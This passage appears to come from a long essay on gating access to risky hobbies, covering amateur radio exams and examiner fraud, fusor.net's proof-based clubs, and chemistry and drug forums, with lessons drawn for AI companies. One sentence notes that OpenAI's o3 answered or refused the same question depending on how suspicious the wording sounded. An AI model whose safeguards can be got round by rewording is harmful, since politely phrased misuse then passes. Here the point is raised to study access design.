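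Examiners may recover expenses but can't take payment or examine their relatives. The law that set up the system also barred employees of radio manufacturers and study-guide publishers from giving exams, since both kinds of business gain when more people pass.

The FCC has twice considered letting fewer examiners vouch for each exam, and both times kept the requirement at three. In the 1990s, W5YI suggested that only the session manager should sign the certification. The FCC refused in *Amendments to the Amateur Service Rules* (1997) and held the three signers "jointly and individually accountable" for each exam. It later proposed cutting the minimum team from three to two, but dropped the idea because commenters persuaded it that three examiners meant fewer errors and less fraud, according to ARRL's *FCC Okays Changes to Amateur Radio Exam Credit, Test Administration*.

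To see why requiring three examiners might matter, suppose that one examiner in 100 is dishonest (an invented figure) and that teams form at random. All three members would be dishonest in only one team in a million. In practice, the leader chooses the members, and a dishonest leader can choose dishonest friends, so the third signature protects best against one person acting alone.

The same FCC decision allowed remote exams. W5YI requires four examiners for these, so that a session can continue if one loses their connection. The examiners scan the applicant's room by camera and record the session, and the team leader keeps the video for at least 45 days.

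### How the volunteers took over

The government prepared and gave the exams for about 70 years. By the early 1980s, FCC staff examined applicants at field offices on only a few days a year, and Clift mentions hams who had to drive 150 miles to sit an exam. The agency was losing staff while it needed more people to give exams and listen for rule-breakers.

Amateurs already had some practice at examining. In 1922 the government created a second-grade licence for people who couldn't reach a field office, and an existing licensee gave them the test. From 1954 volunteers also gave the exam for the beginners' licence, called Novice, although the FCC still graded the written part.

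Congress extended this arrangement to every licence class in 1982 through the *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* (1982), Public Law 97-259. USTTI's training slides, *US amateur radio licensing*, give the number as 97-256. This is almost certainly wrong, since the Act's own text, Clift in November 1982, and a later bill in Congress, the *Amateur Radio Volunteer Services Act of 1996* (1996), all use 97-259. The slides date the first exam under the new system to April 1984, in Alaska.

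By 1997 the FCC was handling applications based on more than 100,000 volunteer-run test papers a year. The volunteers had made exams much easier to reach without the agency having to hire anyone, but the FCC had to trust thousands of people it did not employ.

### Examiner fraud and ordered retests

Some of those people cheated. In a case from Quapaw, Oklahoma, the League's examining branch found apparent irregularities during routine checks of two sessions held in early 1994. It suspended three examiners and told the FCC. According to ARRL's *4 ordered for FCC retests* (1995), the agency gave four licensees 60 days to retake everything they had passed at those sessions. They had to use a different coordinator, and none of the original examiners could take part. The FCC then adjusted their licences to match the new results. The remedy was sensible because honest candidates from a badly run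 session could keep their licences by passing again.

In Oak Park, Michigan, one examiner got around the requirement for three signatures. ARRL's *FCC acts in alleged exam, license fraud cases* (1998) describes the FCC's finding that the examiner had added names to the session's paperwork after the tests were over and forged signatures. Three people, including the examiner's child, had received licences or upgrades without sitting the exams. The forged signatures passed the coordinator's paperwork check, but the other three examiners on the team, who had known nothing about the forgery, remembered who had been in the room and reported what had happened.

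The same bulletin mentions somebody in Puerto Rico who apparently skipped the exam and tried to take over another ham's licence record by altering it. A careful exam can't prevent this kind of fraud, because it targets the licence register.

Nobody knows how common cheating is. The training slides suggest it is probably no more common with volunteer examiners than it would be with government ones, but give no figures. W5YI says its biggest worry is a team that helps applicants pass, which is very hard to detect until word gets around about an "easy" session. It has revoked or suspended several examiners' accreditation, and has more than once suspended a team without concrete evidence of fraud. Suspending a team without such evidence is harsh, though a wrongly suspended examiner loses a volunteer job and keeps their own licence.

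### Taking privileges away in 1967

For about 15 years from 1952, hams with a General licence could use the same frequencies as those with higher licence classes. The League thought this gave people too little reason to keep learning, and proposed what became known as incentive licensing. In 1967 the FCC adopted a version that reserved some frequencies for the Advanced and Extra classes. Generals had to pass another exam to use those frequencies again.

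According to the League's own history, the change caused "a lot of bad feelings" towards the League and effectively stopped the hobby's growth. The history gives no licence counts to support the claim about growth, and other things could have slowed it in those years. The resentment is easier to explain, because Generals who did no further study lost privileges they already had, though they had done nothing wrong. The FCC had presumably meant to reward study. An AI company that moved an ability from a lower tier to a higher one would put its existing lower-tier users in the same position.

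Later reforms avoided this. When the FCC stopped issuing Novice and Advanced licences in 2000, people who already held them could keep and renew them.

### Fewer classes and no Morse test

The FCC (2000) cut the number of licence classes from six to three and the written exams from five to three. It also replaced three Morse tests, the fastest of which required 20 words per minute, with a single test at five words per minute.

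International rules still required Morse for amateurs who used frequencies below 30 megahertz, so the FCC could not yet drop the test completely. Since 1991, it had not required the test for Technicians, who at first could use only the higher frequencies. A world radio conference removed the international requirement in 2003, and the FCC ended Morse testing for everyone in February 2007.

New licences rose sharply around that time. ARRL's *2009 Sees Surge of New Amateur Radio Licensees* reports 16,368 in 2005 and 30,144 in 2009, an increase of 84%. The numbers stayed high, with ARRL counting more than 32,000 new licences in each year from 2014 to 2017 and 31,576 in 2018.

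A beginner could already get a Technician licence without Morse, so the 2007 change didn't make the entry test any easier. We therefore can't conclude that Morse had been keeping out about half of the potential newcomers. But entering the hobby became more worthwhile, because Technicians gained some short-wave privileges and could now reach General by passing one more written exam. Some people may also have held off in 2005, when the FCC had just proposed ending the Morse test, which would make that year a low starting point. The timing fits the idea that people join more readily when they can see a way to advance, though a simple before-and-after comparison can't prove it.

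The total number of licensees grew much more slowly. In 2017 there were 32,196 newcomers, but about 27,000 licences expired or ended, so net growth was only 5,349, according to ARRL's *More than 30,000 New Ham Licensees and 7,000 Amateur Radio Exam Sessions*. Nearly 51% of the 755,430 licensees at the end of 2018 were Technicians, according to ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019). The Technician share varies a lot by state. In April 2026 it was 59% in California and 44% in Alabama, calculated from ARRL's *FCC License Counts* (2026).

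These totals include people who have died or given up the hobby, since a licence lasts ten years. The website *U. S. Amateur Radio Data* describes a 2016 mailing to 238 licensees in which 62 letters came back undelivered, and suggests from this that the true number of hams might be nearer 558,000. The sample was small and some of the 62 may have moved, so this is only a rough correction.

These licence counts don't measure how well the newcomers behave. Testing whether easier licensing led to worse operating would require comparing violations per active ham before and after each change.

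### Who joins, and how they learn

An informal survey by the League's Entry-Level License Committee drew nearly 7,900 responses (ARRL, 2017). The committee argued for changes to the beginners' licence, citing the large number of baby boomers who would soon leave the hobby because of old age. The League later asked the FCC to give Technicians wider short-wave privileges.

More important for access design, newcomers can learn alone because the question pools are public. A person can study the pool at home, take the exam on a video call and never speak to another ham again. The examiners know that the person passed and matched their ID, but not whether they are careful or why they want a transmitter. By contrast, a Level 1 rocket flyer has at least explained a design to two people and flown the rocket in front of them.

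But amateur radio can admit 30,000 people a year this way. An AI company with millions of users could copy a published exam far more easily than a mentorship. It would have to supervise the exam closely, because a language model could answer most of the questions in a public pool for the candidate.

Rule changes in 2025 and 2026 have not changed this system. The FCC gave hams a new short-wave allocation in December 2025 and deleted four obsolete amateur rules the following February. It also planned to exempt hams from a new requirement to report ties to foreign adversaries, partly because there were too many licensees for its staff to process. (ATF gave a similar reason for leaving small rocket motors out of its permit system.) ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026) reports the latest change, an order of 3 December that raises the licence fee from $35 to $45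 on a date not yet announced.

### Call signs and listeners

The FCC's control over a ham continues after the exam, because other people can hear what the ham transmits. Every licensee has a call sign, a unique string of letters and numbers such as W1AW, and must announce it at least every ten minutes during a conversation and again at the end. Anyone listening can look up the call sign in the FCC's database and find the licensee's name. Hams may use a short temporary call sign for a special event, but they must still give their own once an hour.

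FCC rules also forbid hams from encoding messages to hide their meaning, with narrow exceptions such as commands to satellites. Morse and digital modes are allowed because their codes are public. The rule prevents hams from talking privately on the air, but it means listeners can usually tell whether a station is being used for business, harassment or ordinary conversation.

The 1982 law lets the FCC recruit hams as volunteer monitors. They can detect improper transmissions, report them to the agency and send advisory notices to people who seem to have broken the rules, but they can't impose penalties. This limit seems wise, because a warning from another ham may be enough for someone who has made a mistake, and volunteers with the power to fine people might use it against their rivals.

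More serious cases go to the FCC. In a *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023), the agency proposed a $24,000 penalty against a California licensee for apparently disrupting a group's regular on-air meeting and failing to give a call sign. Investigators can trace a signal to its source even when the station doesn't give its call sign. ARRL's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions* (2025) describes agents who used direction-finding equipment in March 2025 and later cited a licensee for alleged unauthorised transmissions and for refusing an inspection.

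Revoking a licence can take years. ARRL's *FCC Turns Down Amateur Licensee's Appeal* (2020) describes the case of a ham accused of deliberate interference. He applied for renewal in 2007, a judge dismissed the application in 2018 and the FCC refused his appeal in 2020. W5YI, by contrast, can drop an examiner at once and allows no appeal. A licence is a legal right to transmit, so the FCC has to hold hearings before taking one away.

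An AI assistant's users can't listen for one another's misuse as hams on a shared frequency can, because their conversations are private and only the company can monitor them. Letting other users read those conversations would be far more intrusive than anything required of radio amateurs, since people tell assistants about their health, work and families.

### The cost of a public register

ARRL's *FCC Licensee Privacy* says the database shows each ham's name, mailing address, call sign, licence class, FCC registration number and answer to a question about felony convictions. The FCC doesn't publish phone numbers, email addresses or social security numbers. Someone annoyed by a ham on the air may therefore be able to look up where that ham lives and go there.

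Some licensees have asked the FCC to hide their addresses, and it has refused. ARRL's *FCC Proposes to Make Past Amateur Radio Address Information Private* (2015) quotes the agency's argument that public addresses help the hobby regulate itself. The FCC also said that hams can list a post office box or a friend's address instead. This weakens the FCC's argument, because self-regulation can't depend on knowing where someone lives if a post office box is good enough. Listing a different address also didn't help people whose home addresses were already in old records.

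The FCC proposed to remove those old addresses from public view. The League objected to hiding the historical records because coordinators use them to check whether an applicant held an earlier licence (ARRL, 2015). An examiner could do that check through a restricted search, without making the records public.

Britain also licenses amateurs in tiers, but makes less information about them public. The three licences, Foundation, Intermediate and Full, differ largely in transmitting power, from 25 watts at Foundation to up to 1,000 at Full. *Amateur radio licences 2026* (2026), the regulator Ofcom's response to a question about how many people held each licence, refers to a published list of call signs. Ofcom keeps names and addresses private, and amateurs can choose whether to appear in a directory. Listeners can still identify a station by its call sign and report it, and Ofcom can find the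 person responsible.

The British arrangement keeps a ham's call sign separate from their name, while the American register lists them together. Other hams need a stable call sign to recognise a repeat offender or a helpful regular, but only the regulator needs to know whose it is. An AI company could similarly let users build a record under a pseudonym while one trusted body held the names, though a leak from that body would still expose everyone. Cryptography can also let people prove a qualification without giving anyone their name.

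## Amateur fusion: an open forum that grades evidence

Hobbyists who fuse atomic nuclei at home have no licensing exam and no safety officer. They share technical advice on fusor.net, a public forum that anyone can read. Its members award two honours, the Plasma Club and the Neutron Club, to builders who can prove what their machines do.

A fusor is a vacuum chamber in which a high voltage pulls charged atoms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, towards the centre. A few collide hard enough to fuse, and about half of these fusions release a neutron. The voltage, often above 10,000 volts according to the Wall Street Journal article *Nuclear Ambitions* (Schechner, 2008), can electrocute the builder. A running fusor also gives off X-rays and some neutrons, and a glass chamber can implode.

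A fusor is neither a bomb nor a power source. Arnoux (2014), writing for the international fusion project ITER, explains in *Do 13 year olds actually build fusion reactors?* that most of the nuclei bounce off each other, which wastes the energy used to accelerate them. In 1999, Richard Hull, an electronics engineer in Virginia, became the first amateur to achieve fusion in a fusor. Hull says the reaction will never sustain itself, and mentions amateur machines that produce about 100,000 neutrons a second from 300 watts of input. That neutron rate corresponds to roughly a ten-millionth of a watt of fusion power.

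In 2008, American regulators largely left the hobby alone. The Food and Drug Administration told Schechner that it did not regulate hobbyists' X-ray sources, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the same of domestic uses of deuterium. State rules varied. Pennsylvania required people to register any device that might emit X-rays, while Virginia did not require registration for personal equipment. Michigan's health department examined a fusor built by Thiago Olson, then a high-school student, and decided it posed no hazard.

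### Open reading and real names

Anyone can read fusor.net's FAQs, construction threads and supplier lists without an account. On one evening in April 2024, 168 of the 171 people online were unregistered guests. The forum then had 4,152 members and about 97,000 posts.

Members must post under their full real names, which appear beside each post, usually with a location. The forum also asks newcomers to introduce themselves, but many have probably skipped this step, since the introductions area held 2,186 threads in April 2024, about half the number of members. Beginners have their own area for quick questions, and a notice on the advanced area suggests that new members post elsewhere.

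Real names let members build a reputation over many years, but they don't reveal anyone's age. Popular Science's *How To Build A Home Fusion Reactor*, a book excerpt, describes how Taylor Wilson became a regular on the technical forums before anyone there realised he was twelve. The rule also reduces young members' privacy, because a teenager who follows it leaves a permanent public record that links a name and a town to dangerous equipment at home. American radio amateurs can at least put a post office box on their licence.

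### The Plasma Club and the Neutron Club

Hull keeps the membership list. In August 2020 he removed every name from the Plasma Club and wrote stricter criteria, because the site was for amateur scientists and not for "the dabbler with a glow in a jar". The first member under the new rules joined in January 2021. Hull also split the Neutron Club into two tiers. Hull sets out what each status requires:

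| Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Plasma Club | A photograph of the plasma; a photograph of the whole apparatus with its instruments and the applicant in view; the gas pressure, voltage and current; earlier posts about the build |
| Neutron Club | Images of the fusor beside a neutron detector or activated sample; full data from the run; answers to members' questions |
| Neutron Club, "elite" tier | Proof that neutrons from the fusor made a substance radioactive, or new research that helps other builders |

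A plasma is an electrically charged gas, and it glows in a fusor. An applicant for the Plasma Club can make a plasma from ordinary air. Without deuterium the machine doesn't fuse anything, but the applicant still has to get a vacuum system, a high-voltage supply and the measuring instruments to work together.

The photograph and the three readings can also be checked against one another. According to Hull, experienced builders can tell from the glow, voltage and current that a pressure gauge is wrong. An applicant who copied plausible numbers from someone else's post would still need a photograph that matched them. Hull makes no exceptions, and tells people who meet 80% of the criteria to work on the remaining 20% and post again.

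The elite tier requires activation, in which neutrons make some of the atoms in a sample, such as silver, radioactive. The sample stays radioactive for a while after the builder switches off the fusor. A reading taken then can't come from the machine's X-rays or electrical noise, so activation is stronger proof than a count taken during the run. Hull also had a social reason for the split. He complained that many younger members had been "in it to win it" and left as soon as they had their title, and he wanted the higher status to go mostly to people who stayed and helped others.

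Anyone who lost a place in the Plasma Club could get it back by sending Hull a link to an old post that met the new criteria. This was easier on people who had already done the work than the amateur radio rules adopted in 1967, which required operators who lost frequencies to pass another exam to regain them.

### Why neutrons are hard to fake

An ordinary electrical discharge can glow brightly but doesn't release neutrons. If a fusor produces them, and there is no other neutron source nearby, it is fusing deuterium. It is hard to show that the detector really counted neutrons, because X-rays, electrical interference and loose wires can all set one off. In *There be neutrons!*, Hull describes about 36 hours of work on his own machine over a long weekend, with many controls to avoid deceiving himself.

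Forum members usually ask for three measurements. The first is a background count with the fusor off, since cosmic rays produce a few neutrons everywhere. The builder then runs the fusor twice, once with the detector tube bare and once with it inside a moderator, a block of hydrogen-rich material that slows neutrons. Slow neutrons trigger this kind of tube far more often than fast ones, so the moderator should raise the count sharply if the fusor is producing neutrons. It would make little difference if the counts came from a loose wire.

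Weak results also need some statistics. If the background is 4 counts a minute, the builder should expect about 40 background counts in ten minutes, give or take roughly 6 (the square root of 40). A ten-minute run with 45 counts would prove nothing, but chance alone would very rarely produce 80.

Professional physicists would ask for more evidence. In March 2014, newspapers around the world reported that Jamie Edwards, a 13-year-old in England, had built a fusion reactor at school. Michael Loughlin, a neutron specialist at ITER, told Arnoux that the neutrons might not have come from fusion. He suggested running the device on ordinary hydrogen to see whether the signal disappeared. Hull's list shows that Edwards was admitted in June 2015, more than a year after the headlines.

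A 2016 thread, *Neutron Club Application* (Chaudhry), shows how members question a claim. A boy who had just turned 14 announced in his first post that he had already achieved fusion. His detector had counted 646 neutrons in 30 seconds before it switched off. Hull thought the count was far too high for the conditions and asked for a background count and for runs with and without the neutron moderator. Nick Peskosky, another member, pointed out that even the boy's background reading was several times what a tube of that size should show.

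They were right to be suspicious, because Chaudhry later found that a wire had been shorting at random. After he replaced it, the background fell to 4 counts a minute. He then bought a bubble detector, a small tube of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. His first pictures showed foam at one end of the tube. Scott Moroch, who had built a fusor as a teenager, suspected that heat from the chamber had caused it. Hull agreed and asked for another run, writing that "proof is proof and we need it." The next run produced seven clean bubbles, and Chaudhry joined the list that September, four months after his first post.

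Seven bubbles is a small count, and his first detector still wasn't working well enough to compare counts with and without a moderator. The members seem to have judged the whole record, including how he responded each time they found a fault. They accepted some doubt in other cases too. Hackaday's *home made farnsworth fusor* (2016) covered Erik Smith after he had reached the Plasma Club but before he had detected neutrons. Two years later, in Smith's *Neutron Club Application*, a member congratulated him on his acceptance and questioned his detector in the same sentence.

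Applicants to the Neutron Club take all the photographs and readings themselves, so a good forger could invent a consistent set. Carl Willis, who helps run the site, therefore slightly overstated the difficulty when he told Popular Science that "You can't fake your way into the Neutron Club." A forger would still have to know how the pressure, voltage, glow and neutron count vary together, and answer questions from people who have run such machines for years. Anyone who could do that would already have much of the knowledge that membership is supposed to show.

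### What the forum controls

The know-how in the forum's archive is open to anyone, but people have to earn recognition and experts' sustained attention. A newcomer can get a few answers just by asking, though long-standing members put much more effort into helping people who post photographs, report failures and come back with better data.

As a result, a lot of safety advice reaches people at about the time they need it. In *Couple of questions*, Whittam had bought a chamber and a pump, and his parents wanted plenty of safety features. He asked where to find lead to absorb neutrons. Dennis Brown told him that lead stops X-rays but not neutrons, and that a badly grounded chamber can become lethal to touch. Members also explained that the power supply he planned to buy was too weak, and Brown warned him that suitable ones can kill. Whittam was probably more likely to read the safety advice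 because it came in the same conversation as help with getting the machine to work.

A general physics forum handled a similar question differently. In *What Are the Key Safety Concerns When Building a Fusor*, JNewman listed five hazards and asked how to estimate the shielding. A moderator replied that the site could not help because of liability and safety, recommended some videos about nuclear disasters and closed the thread. That reply protected the site, but JNewman still had the same plan and knew no more about shielding. JNewman could have found fusor.net with a quick search.

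However, fusor.net's advice may come too late for someone who reads without posting. Chaudhry had long used the site without joining because he felt intimidated by his lack of experience. He had already run his machine before any member could comment on it. Hull told him he was the first person to claim success in a first post, so doing so is rare among people who want recognition. Nobody knows how many others build a fusor from the archive and never post. The 2020 rules give ambitious newcomers a reason to post earlier, since they now need a history of posts about the build.

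The clubs also grade proof of fusion much more strictly than they grade safety. The Plasma Club bans common glass jars, but its criteria don't mention grounding or shielding. With his final data, Chaudhry reported X-ray counts in the hundreds of thousands per minute. He had put lead around parts of the machine, and we can't tell his dose from the counts alone. In his reply, Hull welcomed him to the list without asking about the counts. In rocketry, by contrast, a certification flight fails if the rocket lands dangerously fast, even if it is undamaged.

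Fusor.net can leave its archive open because the person most likely to get hurt is the builder. A fusor would make a poor weapon, and the forum contains little that would help a malicious reader harm a crowd. Chemistry forums can't assume the same about everything their members discuss.

### Young builders and radiation

Hull's list has no minimum age, and it includes a section for people who achieved fusion while still at school. One of them won a $75,000 science prize, and a youth team in the north-western United States has won more than $160,000 in scholarships. Three adults mentor that team, and Hull regrets that there are so few supervised local groups like it.

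Veterans are generally kind to young members but don't lower the standard of proof for them. When Chaudhry got stuck, they encouraged him to find someone nearby with proper calibration equipment and gave him the contact details of a University of Maryland professor who had shown other young members around. In *Helium-3 Fusor Thread*, Oswalt told everyone he was 13 and asked them to correct his mistakes. Parents provide much of the supervision. In *Neutron Club Application*, Machado, a father in Brazil, describes himself as a mentor who often does the dangerous work himself to protect his children. One builder in *Construction of Neutron Grade Fusor* was not allowed to work alone, which limited the machine's running time.

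The forum can't enforce any of this. Chaudhry said that he built his fusor on his own, with his parents' money, and that several suppliers gave him "a really hard time" over buying deuterium, so some suppliers were stricter with a 14-year-old than the clubs were.

Members disagree about how much to worry about radiation. In an early post, Hull argued that amateurs should not be concerned about neutrons at the levels they were then reaching, up to about 100,000 a second, as long as they kept their distance and ran the machine briefly. He said higher outputs would need light shielding. Jon Rosenstiel passed a million neutrons a second in 2002, and Garrett Young reached 2.7 million in 2017. A newcomer who remembered only the reassuring part of the old post could apply it to a much more powerful machine.

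Hull takes X-rays more seriously. They escape through glass and the viewing window. In *X-ray penetration of fusor*, he advises builders to watch the plasma with a cheap camera because eyes are especially sensitive to radiation.

The argument grew sharper in Whittam's thread, where Rich Feldman pointed out that a shield between the operator and the fusor would not stop X-rays that scattered around it. Hull dismissed this as "a nervous-nelly's worry" and cited his own measurements, which showed very little radiation a few steps from his unshielded machine. He added that most people who raised such objections had never run a fusor. Feldman, who had measured radiation from X-ray tubes himself, gave way with good humour. He then ranked everyday cuts and bruises as by far the most likely injuries, followed by electrocution, then implosions, with radiation injury and deuterium fires last. Hull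 agreed about electrocution but put X-ray beams from windows and insulators soon after it, and warned that glass fusors could cause burns as bad as the worst sunburn.

Hull had real measurements, but they came from his own machine, whose window he had pointed at the floor. They may not apply to a beginner's machine, whose window may well point at a chair.

Neither Schechner's article nor the safety thread names anyone injured by an amateur fusor. That is mildly reassuring after so many years, but a club that lists successes might not hear about accidents, because someone who got a bad shock in a garage and gave up the hobby would have no reason to apply for membership.

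### A fusor built with help from Claude

In the summer of 2024, Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student, built a fusor in his San Francisco bedroom with help from Anthropic's assistant Claude. The journalist Ashlee Vance went to see it and published an account, *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor*, in Core Memory in January 2025.

Nazoordeen had built greenhouses as a teenager and had recently helped build timber houses, but he had never worked with electronics. A friend told him about fusor.net. He read what he could find and contacted dozens of people who had tried to build fusors, who gave him advice and warned him that the voltage or the X-rays could kill him. He then gave Claude their emails, along with parts lists, diagrams and sections of books. Claude was reluctant to help at first, but later gave him detailed guidance on how to build the machine and stay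 alive while doing it.

Orwig, in *A 20-Year-Old Built a Nuclear Fusion Prototype*, describes the human help more fully. Nazoordeen got instructions from online forums, travelled across the city to talk to experts in person, and had friends and roommates working beside him. According to Orwig, Claude was especially useful for safety. When Nazoordeen described something risky he was about to do with the wiring, Claude would tell him "absolutely not".

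The basic designs, the first warnings and the practical help in the room came from people. Claude explained the material he had collected and answered his questions as he worked, at any hour. We can't completely separate the two contributions, because some of Claude's answers presumably drew on the hobbyists' emails.

It is also hard to say how much Claude increased Nazoordeen's chance of success. Hobbyists had been building fusors for 25 years without AI, and several were much younger than he was. Hull told Schechner that his first fusor took him "literally 31 days", and Nazoordeen needed about four weeks. But Hull already had years of high-voltage experience and a well-stocked laboratory. Claude and the human advisers may together have made up for some of Nazoordeen's inexperience, but his natural ability could also explain the similar times. Carlos Paz-Soldan, a physicist at Columbia University,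 told Orwig that Nazoordeen was "very capable" and that an average student could not have done it.

The 2024 machine produced plasma but not fusion, which puts it at about the level of the Plasma Club. In January 2025 he presented a new version during a 36-hour livestream. TweakTown's *This man just achieved nuclear fusion on his kitchen bench* reported that it produced neutrons, cost $3,000 and involved OpenAI's o1 pro as well as Claude. Vance, more cautiously, wrote only that the builder had tried to offer some proof of fusion. A long livestream makes a trick harder to hide, but it doesn't replace a background count or a run with ordinary hydrogen.

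The case matters for access design because Claude added patient, individual attention to an archive that was already open. Anyone can read Fusor.net, but people have to earn sustained attention from its experts. An assistant can give individual attention to anyone who has copied the archive into it, and nobody else sees the conversation. On the forum, a dozen experienced builders may look at a photograph and notice a bare wire that the newcomer never thought to ask about. Claude had to rely on what Nazoordeen chose to tell or show it, and could not independently confirm that he was competent.

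A later case relied much more on people. *First in fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes how Aidan McMillan, a schoolboy in Dallas, worked on a fusor for four years under adult supervision. His mother wrote to Los Alamos National Laboratory to find someone who could verify the result. Robert Dwyer, a researcher there, had built a fusor as a teenager with help from Carl Willis, and both men are on Hull's list. Gibson does not mention any use of AI.

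Willis travelled to Dallas with his own neutron detector. He measured at least 150,000 neutrons a second one day before McMillan turned 13, while Dwyer watched remotely. This is better evidence than the Neutron Club normally gets, because an expert took the measurement in person with his own instrument. The two men also made sure McMillan understood the safety precautions, and Dwyer checked the insulation and looked for loose wires that someone could touch.

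## Hobby chemistry: open forums and controlled materials

Home chemistry has no certificates or examiners, and nobody keeps a list of people who have proved a result, as Richard Hull does for fusion. Sciencemadness, a large English-language forum for amateurs, relies on its own customs and a few moderators. Some of what its members discuss could hurt many people, so governments also restrict access, mostly to chemicals rather than to knowledge.

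### How Sciencemadness governs itself

Newcomers have to do some work before experts will help them. *The ScienceMadness Guidelines*, a notice by the moderator Nicodem that has been at the top of the forum since 2012, tells members to search the archive before posting. The archive holds hundreds of thousands of posts, and anyone who asks a common question is likely to get a rude acronym telling them to use the search engine. Members who start a new topic should link to the older ones, so that others can see how much they have read.

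New topics also need references. Nicodem calls a topic without them "effectively worthless" and doesn't accept Wikipedia as the only source. A second post explains how to use chemistry databases to find research papers and patents.

The guidelines also make the person who answers responsible for safety. Members should imagine a worst-case reader who is young, unskilled and irresponsible and mistakes a guess for a fact, and should separate what they know from what they assume. In rocketry, by contrast, the newcomer has to satisfy the witnesses.

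Members do sometimes hold one another to these rules. JeffreyScovil (2014), in *Staying Safe on this Subforum*, told American readers that federal law forbids making explosives without a licence, even for personal use. Bert, an administrator, asked for a published source and quoted ATF pages that appeared to say the opposite, but agreed that the storage and transport rules make the activity hard to do legally. Another member then quoted the statute, which defines a manufacturer to include people who make explosives for their own use. Members never settled the point, but readers could see that the confident first post was disputed.

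Each member's rank appears beside their posts. In threads from 2009 to 2015, people with one or two posts were "Harmless", one with 78 was a "Hazard to Self", those with a few hundred were a "Hazard to Others", and several with 2,000 or more were an "International Hazard". The titles are a joke about the hobby's reputation and measure only how much a member has written. This encourages pointless posts that raise the count, which the guidelines have to forbid. Pseudonyms weaken reputation further because people can start again under a new name. One account in the 2014 thread had the title "Yet another ID of SimpleChemist-238", presumably because the staff had recognised a returning member.

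The forum has a better system for spam reports. When a member's reports prove consistently useful, the software lets them help remove spam without waiting for a moderator. This is a small example of graduated trust, and it depends on a record of decisions that someone can check.

None of these rules closes off a subject. In March 2025 the Sciencemadness index, which visitors could see without logging in, listed 2,331 topics and 50,753 posts under energetic materials, a term that covers explosives and propellants. The other five special-topic sections combined had less than half as many posts. The Rocketry Forum can limit its motor-making area to certified flyers, but Sciencemadness has no outside certificate it could require.

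Moderators therefore have to judge people by how they write. Nicodem allows most "borderline and socially barely acceptable topics" if the discussion stays scientific and the poster's interest is amateur. Commercial projects are unwelcome, and so are people who pose as drug cooks or say they want to blow things up. Tone is easy to check, but a person with bad intentions can learn to write politely and cite papers. OpenAI's o3 had a similar weakness when it answered or refused the same question depending on how suspicious the wording sounded.

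### The argument over contraband and beginners

In July 2009, watson.fawkes, who had joined the forum about eleven months earlier, argued in *More chemists is the best tactic for more acceptance of chemistry* that members worried about posts on prohibited substances but tolerated abuse of newcomers, which did far more damage.

According to watson.fawkes, amateur chemistry needs more chemists for political reasons, because the public accepts a hobby when many people practise it openly. Nearly all of them start out knowing nothing, and a beginner whom veterans insult may never come back. Talk of contraband makes Sciencemadness look bad, but it will go on elsewhere on the internet anyway, so watson.fawkes thinks it does "no new harm" to the hobby as a whole.

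Members who wanted a harder line had reasons too. JeffreyScovil later complained that the authorities don't give home chemists the benefit of the doubt they give model rocket flyers or gun owners, so one person who causes harm can ruin things for the rest. The forum used the word "kewls" for show-offs, mostly teenagers, who pretend to be stupid and to have criminal intent. Nicodem justified intolerance towards them by saying they can quickly degrade any forum. If their posts drive the experts away, serious beginners lose their teachers. Entropy51 had a more immediate worry, and stopped trying to help one newcomer after he posted pictures of dangerously stored chemicals.

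Others doubted that recruitment could work. Starman, from Western Australia, said that the state had already banned owning ordinary laboratory glassware with fitted joints, and that the campaign should have begun 50 years earlier. Watson.fawkes replied that giving up would just hasten a world where only professionals may do chemistry.

Under this proposal, the forum would still have excluded four kinds of people: the flagrantly unsafe, the blatantly illegal, the aggressively lazy and the emotionally violent. Milder cases would have stayed, because people grow up. Veterans would have welcomed a reckless beginner's interest, warned that the current behaviour would eventually end it, and explained what to do differently. Telling beginners that they make everyone else look bad only invites them to swear back.

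That advice is sensible, and it matches what happened on fusor.net, where Whittam got safety warnings along with help on his machine. The claim about contraband is weaker. It holds fairly well for a published recipe that anyone can find in several places, but less well when an expert works out why one person's attempt failed. That answer did not exist until the expert wrote it, and it may be what the person was missing.

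Some members therefore wanted troubleshooting done in public. JeffreyScovil told members to redirect private questions about making explosives to the relevant thread, and to ignore requests to buy chemicals for someone else. He mainly wanted to keep members from being arrested, but a public answer also lets others correct a dangerous mistake. Even the staff had no single rule on individual help. Gdflp, a moderator, saw no harm in private replies about theory as long as members weren't assisting something obviously illegal.

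### RogueSci and The Hive

RogueSci, also called The Explosives and Weapons Forum, was much more permissive. According to Sciencemadness Wiki's *RogueSci*, it opened in 1998, reached at least 100,000 unique visitors at its peak, went offline several times and closed for good in 2009. The wiki describes "insane and unsafe experimentation" with explosives, weapons and poisons, and attributes part of the forum's bad reputation to some members' deaths and legal problems. It doesn't specify which of these, if any, led to the closure. The entry is a stub on a neighbouring community's site, so its judgements may not be neutral.

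Two people who had registered on RogueSci were later involved in bomb explosions. One was a Finnish student who bombed a shopping centre in 2002, and the other was reportedly a 15-year-old in Sweden. Registration doesn't prove that either learned anything decisive on the forum. Two people out of 100,000 would be a tiny share of the audience, so anyone judging the forum by its typical visitor would have missed them. RogueSci also carried ordinary chemistry, and a few of its former members moved to Sciencemadness.

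The Hive, which ran from 1997 to 2004, was a forum about making illegal drugs. Its founder also owned a chemical supply company, and American authorities prosecuted him. He was close to both the know-how and the supplies, unlike at RogueSci, where the danger came from what members did with the information. When a forum only publishes text, its readers still have to find materials and avoid notice by themselves.

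### What moderators removed from drug forums

Researchers have studied forums for people who use drugs more systematically. In *Home Manufacture of Drugs*, a study in Liverpool John Moores University's research archive, Grund, Alves and colleagues asked whether such forums encourage people to make drugs at home or help reduce the harm. They searched five public English-language sites for discussions of three drugs that people commonly make themselves, and found 614 threads. After they removed duplicates, news reports, polls and incomprehensible posts, 36 threads remained, with about 13,000 words posted under 104 pseudonyms. They sorted the posts into themes by hand.

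The forums described themselves as harm-reduction communities, meaning they try to make drug use less dangerous without demanding that people quit. They allowed members to discuss purifying a finished drug but not making one. Moderators closed 14 threads directly about synthesis. In one case, the moderator mentioned recent outside attention and the poster's plainly stated intent, and suggested that chemistry sites could help with academic research instead. Experienced members supported the rule and often mocked beginners who asked about synthesis.

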